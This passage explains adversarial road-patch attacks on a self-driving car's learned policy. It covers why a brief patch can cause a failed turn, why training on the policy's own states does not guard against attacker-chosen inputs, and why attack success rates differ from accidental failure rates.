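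A brief attack can be enough when the policy has little time to recover. A heading error of a few degrees can make the car fail a turn, whether the error comes from an attacker's patch or the policy's own plan.

Training on a policy's own states works against accidental errors because a policy tends to repeat them. An attacker, however, chooses the input after training and can search for one that the examples don't cover. Once the car has passed the patch, it is off course but its camera shows the road correctly again, as after an accidental error. A policy that has practiced recovering may then return to its lane if there is still room. The road-patch tests don't measure this recovery because they count the attack as a success as soon as the car crosses the lane line.

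An attack's success rate also means something different from the rate of accidental failures, such as the failed turns at junctions, which occur without an attacker. A 100% success rate applies only when a patch is present, and doesn't measure how often anyone would place one.
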